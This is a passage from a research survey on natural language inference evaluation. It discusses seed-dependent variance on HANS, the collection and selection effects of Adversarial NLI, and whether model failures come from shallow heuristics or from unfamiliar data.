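Models that differ only in their random seed can score very differently on HANS because MultiNLI has too few examples that show when word overlap is misleading. How much a model relies on overlap therefore depends partly on chance during training. HANS magnifies these differences because each of its templates produces 1,000 nearly identical problems.

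McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured this variation by fine-tuning BERT-base on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and went through the training data three times. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small output layer that picks the label and the order of the training examples.

On MultiNLI's matched development set, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on another 526. Some of those 526 have doubtful gold labels, and others require counting or everyday knowledge, such as the fact that nodding isn't shaking your head. One is a contradiction in which the hypothesis reuses much of the premise but swaps the names of two horses.

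The same models disagreed widely on the non-entailed half of HANS.

| Non-entailed HANS pairs | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all five templates | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
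| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence, all five templates | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent, all five templates | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

No model scored below 93% on the entailed half for any of the three heuristics. The models were also consistent on the passive sentences, where all of them failed.

This spread helps explain why earlier results seemed to conflict. BERT got 16% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right in the original HANS paper and 54.7% in Chien and Kalita's, and both scores fall within the range of the 100 runs.

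Seeds don't explain every difference between papers, though. The 100 models average about 15% accuracy on the whole non-entailed half, while the ten that Min and colleagues trained with the same settings average about 7%. Even on a cautious estimate, that gap is about four standard errors. Min and colleagues used newer software and hardware, which may explain the gap.

### Why are some test sets so much less stable than others?

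In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained eight models on SNLI and MultiNLI together, using ten seeds per model. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation for two of the models.

| Test set | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 84.7% ± 0.2 | 90.0% ± 0.2 |
| SNLI | 91.2% ± 0.1 | 93.1% ± 0.1 |
| SNLI-Hard | 81.3% ± 0.4 | 84.4% ± 0.3 |
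| SICK | 57.2% ± 0.3 | 57.8% ± 0.3 |
| HANS, both halves | 62.3% ± 1.5 | 75.9% ± 1.0 |
| Stress test, negation | 55.4% ± 0.7 | 60.0% ± 2.0 |
| Stress test, numbers | 39.0% ± 3.8 | 61.3% ± 5.3 |

The standard deviation for HANS looks modest because it describes overall accuracy, which averages six groups. If accuracy varies only on the non-entailed overlap pairs, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard deviation of overall accuracy is just 2 points.

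SICK is as hard for these models as some of the unstable sets, but its scores barely change with the seed. So unfamiliar data and low accuracy don't by themselves make a score unstable. The least stable sets all contain examples that researchers generated by rule, which makes many of those examples nearly alike.

To see why this matters, let Cᵢ be 1 if a model labels pair i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Across seeds, the variance of accuracy on N pairs is

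Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first term comes from individual answers that change from seed to seed, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The second is large when many answers change together, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't reduce it. If BERT's answers on HANS varied independently, the standard deviation of its accuracy would be 0.10 points instead of 1.51. On MultiNLI it would be 0.18 instead of 0.24, so correlated answers matter much less there.

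The effect is clearest within a single template. If a model had an independent 19% chance of getting each of the 1,000 subject-object swaps right, its score would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The standard deviation across the 100 runs was 17 points, which is what we would expect from about five independent pairs. More examples from the same template would therefore hardly make the score more stable.

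*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) shows that the second term, after a tiny rescaling, estimates how much accuracy would vary between the models on an unlimited supply of similar test data. For BERT-base, the corresponding standard deviation is about 0.16 points on MultiNLI and 1.5 on HANS. Part of the small spread on MultiNLI is therefore due to chance in the choice of test pairs, while the spread on HANS reflects real differences between models.

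Accuracy on the less stable sets also fluctuates within a single training run. Zhou and colleagues saved each model every 500 training steps and found that a version's accuracy on MultiNLI poorly predicted its accuracy on these sets. They used 80% of HANS to choose the best version of each BERT model and tested it on the remaining 20%. This raised mean accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

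### What happens when two rules fit the training data?

Correlated examples explain why a difference between two models has such a large effect on their scores, but not why the models differ. McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end in many different solutions that fit MultiNLI about equally well. By the original HANS paper's count, only 261 training pairs contradict the overlap heuristic, so a model can fit the data well whether or not it uses the heuristic.

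Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) show how this can happen with a controlled experiment in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb, and both rules gave the right answer on every training example. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second rule produces a grammatical question.

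Every model scored 100% on new questions that fitted both rules. Which rule they learned depended on the extra sentences they practised copying. Without any sentences that had a clause in the middle, like the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing, all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule. With only such sentences, most seeds learned it. With a mixture, some seeds ended at 100% on the questions that separate the rules, others ended at 0%, and the rest kept fluctuating during training.

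The BERT models' scores on HANS don't split so neatly into successes and failures. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, still found two groups among the same 100 models. They took the weights of two models, θ_A and θ_B, and mixed them in different proportions:

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

They then measured each mixture's loss on MultiNLI, where a higher loss means worse predictions of the labels. The loss stayed low all the way between some pairs of models, but between others it rose and then fell, as if the two models lay in separate valleys with a ridge between them.

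Juneja and colleagues sorted the models into two groups by the height of these ridges, without using HANS. The larger group of 88 models averaged 30.1% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, and the other 12 averaged 9.6%. The two groups' MultiNLI averages were only half a point apart, at 84.4% and 83.9%.

The difference between the two groups accounts for only about 30% of the variance on the overlap pairs, by our calculation from the groups' sizes, means and standard deviations. Most of the rest is variation within the larger group. Models in that group tended to do worse on the non-entailed constituent pairs, apparently because they had learned enough grammar to use the constituent heuristic.

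Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between the two groups along which the loss on MultiNLI stayed nearly constant, so the valleys aren't completely separate. Models fine-tuned from RoBERTa did better on the overlap pairs and didn't form clear groups, so the split may be due to BERT's shorter pretraining.

### Where in the network do the models differ?

The models seem to differ mostly in BERT's last few layers. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the non-entailed overlap pairs. They used model stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, and tested the combined models on MultiNLI.

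Joining two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy, whichever layer the switch came at. Joining a good model to a bad one was also harmless if the switch came early, but accuracy dropped clearly if it came after about three-quarters of the layers. A statistical comparison of the models' internal representations showed a similar pattern. The early layers therefore seem to compute much the same thing in every model, while the last few use the results differently.

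But the better models may not have replaced the heuristic with a separate method. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) removed different parts of a single BERT model while keeping its MultiNLI accuracy within about three points of the full model's. The reduced versions varied on HANS much as models trained with different seeds do. On one template with "if" clauses, their scores ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

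Every reduced version of the model, including those that failed on HANS, kept the same nine attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Four of the nine mainly linked words that appeared in both sentences. Removing three of the nine cut accuracy on subject-object swaps from 86.7% to 3.6%, while MultiNLI accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. If the model had contained separate heuristic and better solutions, removing the heads behind the heuristic should have improved accuracy on HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that the model first learns to detect overlap and then adds more heads that use this information to reach better answers.

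This account fits the gradual spread of BERT's scores better than a choice between two rules does, since some runs may have added more of this machinery than others. It would also explain why longer training helps. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on HANS started rising well after accuracy on MultiNLI had levelled off. Min and colleagues report that fine-tuning for more than ten passes through the data, instead of the usual three, significantly improves HANS scores.

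### How many runs does a HANS score need?

If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of s points, the 95% confidence interval around the mean of n runs extends about 1.96 × s/√n points either way. The table uses s = 12, which McCoy and colleagues measured on the non-entailed overlap pairs, and an assumed mean accuracy of 28%. The last column shows how large a difference between two training methods must be before its 95% interval excludes zero. This threshold is √2 times the margin for a single mean because both means are uncertain.

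| Runs per method | Margin of error (points) | Interval around 28% | Difference needed between two methods (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 | 4% to 52% | 33.3 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 17% to 39% | 14.9 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 23% to 33% | 7.4 |

Even a five-point improvement would need about 45 runs of each method to pass this test. Every margin is about 40% wider for subject-object swaps, because their standard deviation is 17 points.

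These margins assume that researchers know the standard deviation. If they estimate it from their own runs, the margin grows from 10.5 to about 15 points for five runs, and is about 30 for three. Three runs are still common. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), which tests ways of removing shortcuts, uses three seeds of BERT-base for HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava also used three. With ordinary training, their BERT averaged 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, with a standard deviation of 9.8. Some of their differences between methods for removing heuristics are much smaller than the variation between seeds.

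A careful report on HANS should therefore include:

- the number of runs, and either every score or the mean and standard deviation
- separate scores for the entailed and non-entailed pairs of each heuristic
- what varied between runs, such as the output layer's starting weights, the order of examples or the pretraining
- the training data, the length of training, the software, and how the researchers chose the final version of each model

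Zhou and colleagues also recommend reporting the two parts of the variance separately, so readers can see whether individual answers are unstable or many similar answers change together.

### Are larger models more stable?

There is little evidence on larger models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds of a large model because fine-tuning is expensive. Most of the recent measurements use standard benchmarks, where even BERT-base is often stable across seeds.

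Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.07 points on a large set of question pairs, but 18.2 points on one version of RTE, a small entailment dataset. The mean score on that version was 69.6%, compared with 84.0% on another benchmark's version of the same task, so some runs probably failed to learn the task. This differs from the problem on HANS, where every model had learned MultiNLI well.

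Much larger models can be consistent on ordinary tests. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on random inputs as a baseline, and their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points over three runs. But BERT was stable on MultiNLI and not on HANS, so stability on one test doesn't guarantee it on another. Boglioni and colleagues' OPT model, though it had 30 billion parameters, had a standard deviation of 14 points on SNLI after training on 128 MultiNLI pairs.

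All these experiments started each model from fixed pretrained weights, so they leave out variation from pretraining. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' word predictions became more alike again late in pretraining, while those of the smallest models never did. Larger models may still behave differently from one another after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned Pythia models that differed in their pretraining seed, then tested whether they could combine two facts they had learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for the models with 160 million parameters, and from 30% to 54% for those with 410 million.

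## How was Adversarial NLI collected, and what does a low score on it mean?

Nie and colleagues collected Adversarial NLI (ANLI) by paying people to write hypotheses until a chosen target model labelled one wrongly. The test sets contain only examples that the target model got wrong. A model with a low score therefore shares many of the target model's weaknesses, but it may still get most inferences right.

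Unlike with HANS, nobody chose the weaknesses in advance. Crowdworkers had to find them, over three rounds, each against a stronger target model.

### One round, step by step

An example from the third round shows the procedure.

1. A writer on Mechanical Turk receives a premise of several sentences and a target label. Here the premise is a news story about a motorcyclist who left the road and hit a lamppost, and the label is entailment, which the instructions call "definitely correct".
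2. The writer types a hypothesis: "The Lamppost was stationary."
3. The target model labels the pair immediately, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label. RoBERTa chose neutral, so the writer had succeeded and explained why the model might have failed. If RoBERTa had chosen entailment, the writer would have tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in the later ones.
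4. Two other workers label the pair. If both agree with the writer, as they did here, the example counts as a verified error. If only one does, a third worker breaks the tie. If the first two agree on a different label, theirs replaces the writer's, and the example can only go into the training data.
5. After enough examples, the researchers set aside new development and test sets, train a new target model on all the data so far, and start again with new premises.

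Writers earned a bonus for each verified error. Only verified errors could enter the development and test sets, which have almost equal numbers of each label. The training sets also include the attempts that the target model labelled correctly, and nobody checked those labels. Judging by the error rates and the sizes of the sets, about 6% of ANLI's training examples are verified errors.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
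|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT-large | Several copies of RoBERTa-large | Several copies of RoBERTa-large |
| Target model's training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Source of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to articles, an older RTE set |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
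| Development and test pairs | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,200 each |
| Attempts on which the model and writer disagreed | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Verified errors, as a share of attempts | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Tries per premise and label, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) |

The copies of RoBERTa differed in their random seeds. The software picked one at random for each attempt, so writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single training run.

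RoBERTa was much harder to fool than BERT. The verified error rate rose slightly in round 3, but only because of the new sources. It fell to 6.92% on Wikipedia premises and was about 9% on premises from the new sources.

Verifiers confirmed 62% of the models' apparent errors in round 1, but only about half in rounds 2 and 3. So when RoBERTa disagreed with a writer, the verifiers often didn't support the writer either.

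### Why does BERT score zero?

BERT scores 0% on the round 1 test set, even though writers fooled it with fewer than a fifth of their attempts. The test set contains none of the attempts that BERT got right, so it can't score anything else. This selection effect also changes what other models' scores mean. For any other model,

accuracy on the test set = 1 − P(both models wrong) / P(target model wrong)

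where the probabilities refer to everything the writers tried. Suppose a second model also gets 18% of the attempts wrong. If it fails on exactly the same attempts as BERT, it scores 0%. If its errors are unrelated to BERT's, it scores 82%, and if the two never fail on the same attempt, it scores 100%. The score depends on which errors a model makes as well as how many.

RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 47.6% on the round 1 test set, so it shared about half of BERT's errors. In rounds 2 and 3, the RoBERTa target models scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds. They scored above zero because writers had sometimes faced a different copy of the model. But both scores are well below the 33% expected from guessing, so the copies must have shared many weaknesses.

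### The first results

The table shows accuracy on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, which uses the matched development set. "All" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| BERT | All | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 90.4% | 86.0% |
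| XLNet | All | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa | All | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | All | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% | 60.2% |

Training on ANLI and FEVER raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 22 to 26 points in each round, without lowering its scores on SNLI or MultiNLI. BERT's scores on those two datasets each fell by just under a point. Adding FEVER alone helped only in round 1, by about six points, so nearly all the improvement comes from ANLI.

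To rule out the effect of simply having more training data, Nie and colleagues replaced some SNLI and MultiNLI pairs with the same number of ANLI pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy on the three ANLI development sets rose from 48.0% to 73.3%, from 24.8% to 42.4% and from 31.1% to 40.5%, while its SNLI and MultiNLI scores changed by no more than 0.1 points. Nie and colleagues concluded that adversarial data is more efficient, which these results clearly support for ANLI but not for SNLI and MultiNLI.

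*Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) reports that adding 600,000 ordinary pairs from MultiNLI and FEVER improved accuracy on ANLI by only 0.6 points.

Having the premise hardly helped RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3. It scored 2.6 and 1.6 points higher than the hypothesis-only version, and with so few test pairs, differences of this size could be due to chance. The selection effect is a better explanation than poor ANLI training data, because RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone scored 86.3% on MultiNLI, about the same as BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The round 2 and 3 test sets contain the pairs that a RoBERTa model got wrong even with the premise, so the premise should help another RoBERTa model least there.

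The hypothesis-only scores also show that adversarial collection removed the annotation artefacts of SNLI and MultiNLI from the test sets but introduced new ones. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on those datasets scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI, no better than guessing. This makes sense because the target models had learned the same artefacts, so hypotheses that followed them rarely fooled a model. But after training on ANLI, the hypothesis-only model scored well above chance, so ANLI's writers must have had their own habits that hinted at the label.

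Nie and colleagues tried to limit the effect of writers' individual habits by using some writers only for the test sets. They describe the difference on these writers' examples as negligible, but RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 49.7% on them, compared with 53.7% on the full test set, and BERT's score was five points lower. Models that hadn't trained on ANLI did no worse on these examples, so part of the improvement from training on ANLI probably comes from learning how particular people write.

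### What fooled the models?

Nie and colleagues had an expert read 500 development examples from each round and note what kinds of inference they required. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) extended this to all 3,200 development examples. One linguist spent several hundred hours annotating them with 40 detailed tags, and tagged a feature only if it helped determine the label. A second expert tagged 200 of the examples, and the two agreed on 92% of decisions about the broad types below, several of which can apply to the same example.

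| Type of inference | What it covers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Dates, ages, counting | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | Word meanings, negation, comparisons, "and" and "or" | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference | Pronouns, names, family relationships | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky | Word order, implied meanings, wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning | Plausibility, facts, parts and wholes | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

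The original paper puts the share of round 3 examples involving numerical inference at 10% in its table and 17% in its text. The table's average across the three rounds is consistent with 10%, but the full re-annotation found 20.3%, so about a fifth is the safest estimate.

The change in premises explains the drop in numerical inference in round 3 better than any improvement in how the target models handled numbers. Numerical inference appears in 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples, but in 17.2% of the news examples, 10.5% of the how-to examples and 3.5% of the fiction. Based on these figures and those from the first two rounds, it probably still appears in about 40% of round 3's Wikipedia examples.

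These are shares of the remaining errors, so RoBERTa may have improved on numbers and on everything else by a similar amount. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy on Naik and colleagues' numerical stress test from 62.1% to 80.6%, but barely changed its scores on their negation and word-overlap tests.

The selection effect also distorts the re-annotation's comparison of genres. A RoBERTa model from round 3 gave the correct label a mean probability of 0.55 on Wikipedia examples and 0.22 to 0.26 on the other sources. Williams and colleagues describe Wikipedia as the easiest genre. But the examples from other sources all come from round 3, and one of these RoBERTa models had misclassified each of them. Most of the Wikipedia examples come from earlier rounds, and the model was trained on data from those rounds.

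### Does ANLI test inference or general knowledge?

In the original analysis, 58% of examples needed reasoning or facts from outside the premise, so a model could fail because it lacks a fact, even if it understands both sentences. Some of these facts go out of date. One premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the hypothesis is that it "is both 41 years old and 15 years old." The gold label is entailment because those ages were correct in 2019, when the hypothesis was written. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that works out their current ages will get this example wrong.

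The 58% overstates the problem, though, because the category also includes judgements about how plausible a hypothesis is. In the re-annotation, at least 90% of neutral examples have the reasoning tag, but only about 36% to 47% of contradictions do. Neutral hypotheses usually add something the premise leaves open, so the annotator probably had to judge whether it was likely. The narrower tag for facts applies to about 19% of examples in round 1 and a quarter in the later rounds. NLI has allowed ordinary background knowledge since the first RTE challenge, so needing a fact doesn't make an example invalid.

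### Is the test unfair to the target model?

RoBERTa does worse on rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI than its scores on other tests would suggest. In Nie and colleagues' results, XLNet beats it by 1.8 points in round 2 and 3.9 in round 3, even though RoBERTa is better on SNLI and MultiNLI. BERT comes within a point of RoBERTa in both rounds, despite scoring five points lower on MultiNLI.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested a wider range of models, training them on SNLI and MultiNLI but not on ANLI. Most scored near chance in rounds 2 and 3. The largest versions of DeBERTa did better, while RoBERTa-large, the target model, fell clearly below chance. Only two of the models tested had been targets, so Phang and colleagues didn't draw a strong conclusion about adversarial collection.

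They found a clearer problem with AFLite, an automatic method that removes existing test examples that a chosen model finds easy. Most of their models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model. The ranking depended on which model was used for filtering, and a model usually fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model. Annotators had also often disagreed on the remaining examples. ANLI may not have these problems to the same degree, because people wrote new examples for it and others checked them.

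*Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for collecting data this way, acknowledges that examples can depend too heavily on the target model. As a remedy, it proposes using several kinds of model as targets, and a fourth round of ANLI began with two.

An experiment on question answering suggests that models share many weaknesses. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) had workers write questions that fooled BERT, so BERT got none of them exactly right. RoBERTa, which had trained on the same data but hadn't been a target, got only 7.3% exactly right, compared with 32.7% of questions that people wrote without trying to fool a model.

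### Does keeping only the errors leave too much out?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that finding examples on which models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. For example, if the target model handles negation well, writers won't fool it with negation, so the test will contain little negation. A new model that is bad at negation will lose few points for it, and can beat the target model by making different errors instead of fewer. Bowman and Dahl also point out that any imperfect model would fail a test made entirely of its own errors.

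Kaushik and colleagues' experiment shows this loss of coverage. They randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool, so any differences should come from the method. Among questions written without a model, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". In an equally large set of questions that fooled BERT, only 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who". Kaushik and colleagues suggest that workers stopped asking about dates and people because BERT was good at those questions.

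The same experiment tested whether adversarial questions are better for training. Training on them raised RoBERTa's exact-match score on other adversarial tests by 6 to 9 points over training on ordinary questions. But BERT did significantly better on nine of 12 question-answering datasets from other sources after training on ordinary questions. Training on a random selection of the adversarial workers' attempts usually worked better than training only on their successes, perhaps because the failed attempts restored some of the missing variety.

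*Dynabench* defends adversarial collection by arguing that a system used in a critical setting must handle the worst cases as well as perform well on average. It recommends testing on every round together with good ordinary test sets. This answers Bowman and Dahl's objection if researchers report all those scores, but the ANLI score alone still doesn't measure general ability.

### Can more rounds fill the gaps?

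In principle, repeated rounds could restore the variety, because each new target model learns from the last one's errors and writers then have to find new ways to fool it. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied this mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*.

Suppose each new model gets at most a share ε of its training data wrong. The second model's data is half original examples and half the first model's errors, so it can be wrong on at most 2ε of those errors. Since the first model was wrong on at most ε of the original examples, both models are wrong on at most

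ε × 2ε = 2ε²

If ε is 5%, that is 0.5%. A majority vote of three models fails only where at least two fail, so three rounds can reduce the error from order ε to order ε². The theory guarantees no progress after that, because later models can get wrong what earlier ones got right. This is a worst case, so further rounds could still help in practice. ANLI also used its latest models instead of a vote across rounds.

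Wrong labels are another problem, because they make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as the model improves. If 2% of the labels were wrong, they would account for about a sixth of the apparent errors of a model that misjudges 10% of correctly labelled examples, but about two-thirds for a model that misjudges 1%.

There is little sign of this in ANLI after verification. The expert re-annotator disagreed with 3.3% of the labels in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3. Still, verifiers can share a writer's looser idea of entailment. In one premise, Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The target model predicted entailment, which is logically correct, but the writer and both verifiers chose contradiction.

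*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 rounds of adversarial data collection. To keep this affordable, the study used only ten paragraphs as premises and two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Separate groups of workers wrote 11,000 hypotheses under each of three conditions: without a model, against a model that never changed, and against a RoBERTa model that was retrained on the new examples after every round. For the final test, NLI researchers wrote about 1,000 hypotheses for the same ten paragraphs, without a target model.

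For the first four rounds, training on the ordinary hypotheses worked best. After 20 rounds, training on the examples written against the changing model worked best. It gave 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than training on the ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. People scored 93.2%. A different model, ALBERT, also did better with the adversarial data, scoring 85.8% compared with 83.1% for the ordinary data. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much, but by then more ordinary data no longer helped much.

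The adversarial examples were also more varied, with about 8% more distinct words and 10% more distinct word pairs than the ordinary ones. They contained fewer artefacts too, since a model given only the hypothesis scored 69.7% on them and 75.4% on the ordinary data. These results are the best evidence against the claim that adversarial collection must narrow the data, and they suggest that ANLI's collection may have stopped too early. Other researchers have since sought variety differently. For WANLI, a language model wrote examples, and people revised and labelled them.

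However, the improvement was limited to new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs. Wallace and colleagues found that all three kinds of training data gave similar accuracy on HANS and MultiNLI's mismatched set, no better than the model's accuracy before any of this training. A high score on ANLI may therefore be weak evidence of whether a model relies on shortcuts such as word overlap. Without fine-tuning, current general-purpose models still vary widely on ANLI, from 57.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 71.4% for GPT-4o in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), though writers did not choose the examples to fool either model.

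## Do the failures come from unfamiliar text or from shallow heuristics?

Most failures on HANS come from shallow heuristics. The causes are harder to separate on the other test sets, because the sentences, the labelling rules and the usefulness of shortcuts can all change at once.

### Three things that can change

Let x be a sentence pair and y its label. The input distribution p(x) is the chance that each pair appears in a dataset. The labelling convention p(y | x) is the chance that annotators give each label to a particular pair. Moving from travel guides to fundraising letters changes p(x), while dropping the assumption that both sentences describe the same scene changes p(y | x).

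A shortcut depends on some feature s of the pair, such as every word of the hypothesis also appearing in the premise. The shortcut link, p(y | s), is the probability of each label y among pairs with that feature. About 89% of the full-overlap pairs in MultiNLI's training data are entailments, compared with 50% in HANS. A model that relies on the link it learned from MultiNLI will therefore fail on HANS, even if the text is familiar.

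The shortcut link depends on the inputs and the labelling convention:

p(y | s) = Σ p(y | x) p(x | s), summed over all pairs x with feature s

So the link can change because the dataset contains different pairs, even if annotators would label every pair as before. *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) gives figures that show this within SNLI. When one sentence contains an antonym of a word in the other, the pair is a contradiction 61% of the time. Among the pairs with the most word overlap, that figure is only 29%.

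*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review that classifies tests of this kind, has no separate category for shortcuts. It classifies HANS as a change in inputs, like a change of genre. That is correct by its definitions, but a heuristic can work well in a new genre and still fail on HANS. The review uses "label shift" to mean a change in p(y | x), while *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses it to mean a change in how common each label is.

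| Test set, for a model trained on SNLI or MultiNLI | Inputs | Labelling convention | Shortcut link |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI mismatched | New genres of premise, familiar style of hypothesis | Same | Nearly the same |
| SNLI to MultiNLI, or the reverse | Very different premises | Nearly the same instructions | Partly different, since writers' habits vary with the text |
| SNLI-Hard | Selected from SNLI's own test pairs | Same, but probably more labelling mistakes | Weakened or reversed for telling words |
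| SICK | Familiar captions for an SNLI model, but more negation | Different boundary between neutral and contradiction | Different, since nobody wrote hypotheses to fit a label |
| HANS | Short template sentences | Much the same, with two labels merged | Full overlap no longer predicts entailment |
| Adversarial NLI | Longer premises, several new sources | Similar, with checked labels | Old annotation artefacts no longer help |

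HANS breaks the link between shortcuts and labels, but its short template sentences also look little like MultiNLI's. A low HANS score therefore doesn't prove by itself that a model uses a heuristic.

### What each explanation predicts

If unfamiliar text confuses a model, the model should make mistakes on both entailed and non-entailed pairs. If the model relies on a heuristic, it should make most of its mistakes on pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong label, and do well on the rest. If the new dataset uses a different labelling convention, the model should mainly confuse the two labels that the datasets separate differently, as when models trained on SNLI label neutral SICK pairs as contradictions.

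BERT's errors on HANS fit the heuristic explanation, since nearly all of them were on the non-entailed half, while crowdworkers' errors were evenly spread.

Dasgupta and colleagues' results make it unlikely that one-sided errors occur because a model defaults to "entailment" when it is uncertain, whatever the sentences look like. They tested InferSent, a model trained on SNLI that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, on simple comparisons, with premises such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man".

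- When the hypothesis had exactly the same words, InferSent mostly answered "entailment", even if the man and woman had swapped places.
- When the sentences differed by "more" and "less", it tended to answer "contradiction", even for "The man is less cheerful than the woman", which follows from the premise.
- When only one sentence contained "not", it again favoured "contradiction".

All these sentences are equally unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity can't explain why InferSent's preferred answer changed with their surface features. Each preference matches a pattern in SNLI, where, for example, 58% of pairs with a negation are contradictions. In Rajaee and colleagues' experiment, BERT's errors on SNLI captions also varied with overlap. It wrongly accepted hypotheses at full overlap and wrongly rejected them at low overlap.

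The one-sided errors don't depend on HANS's odd vocabulary either. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) took premises from MultiNLI's training set that contain verbs such as "lend". They had crowdworkers replace other parts of each sentence, then generated the hypotheses by rule. In one premise, allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land. This entails that they have promised to lend some of their land to Italy, but not that they have promised to lend Italy. BERT trained on MultiNLI classified 99.9% of the entailed pairs correctly, but only 2.3% of the non-entailed pairs.

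BERT's results followed a different pattern in a second test by Rozen and colleagues, where the hypotheses changed a number or added "more than" or "less than". BERT got about half the entailments and contradictions right, but under 2% of the neutral pairs. If it had relied only on overlap, it would have answered "entailment" nearly every time. It seems to have treated a changed number as a sign of either entailment or contradiction.

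### What does a quick repair prove?

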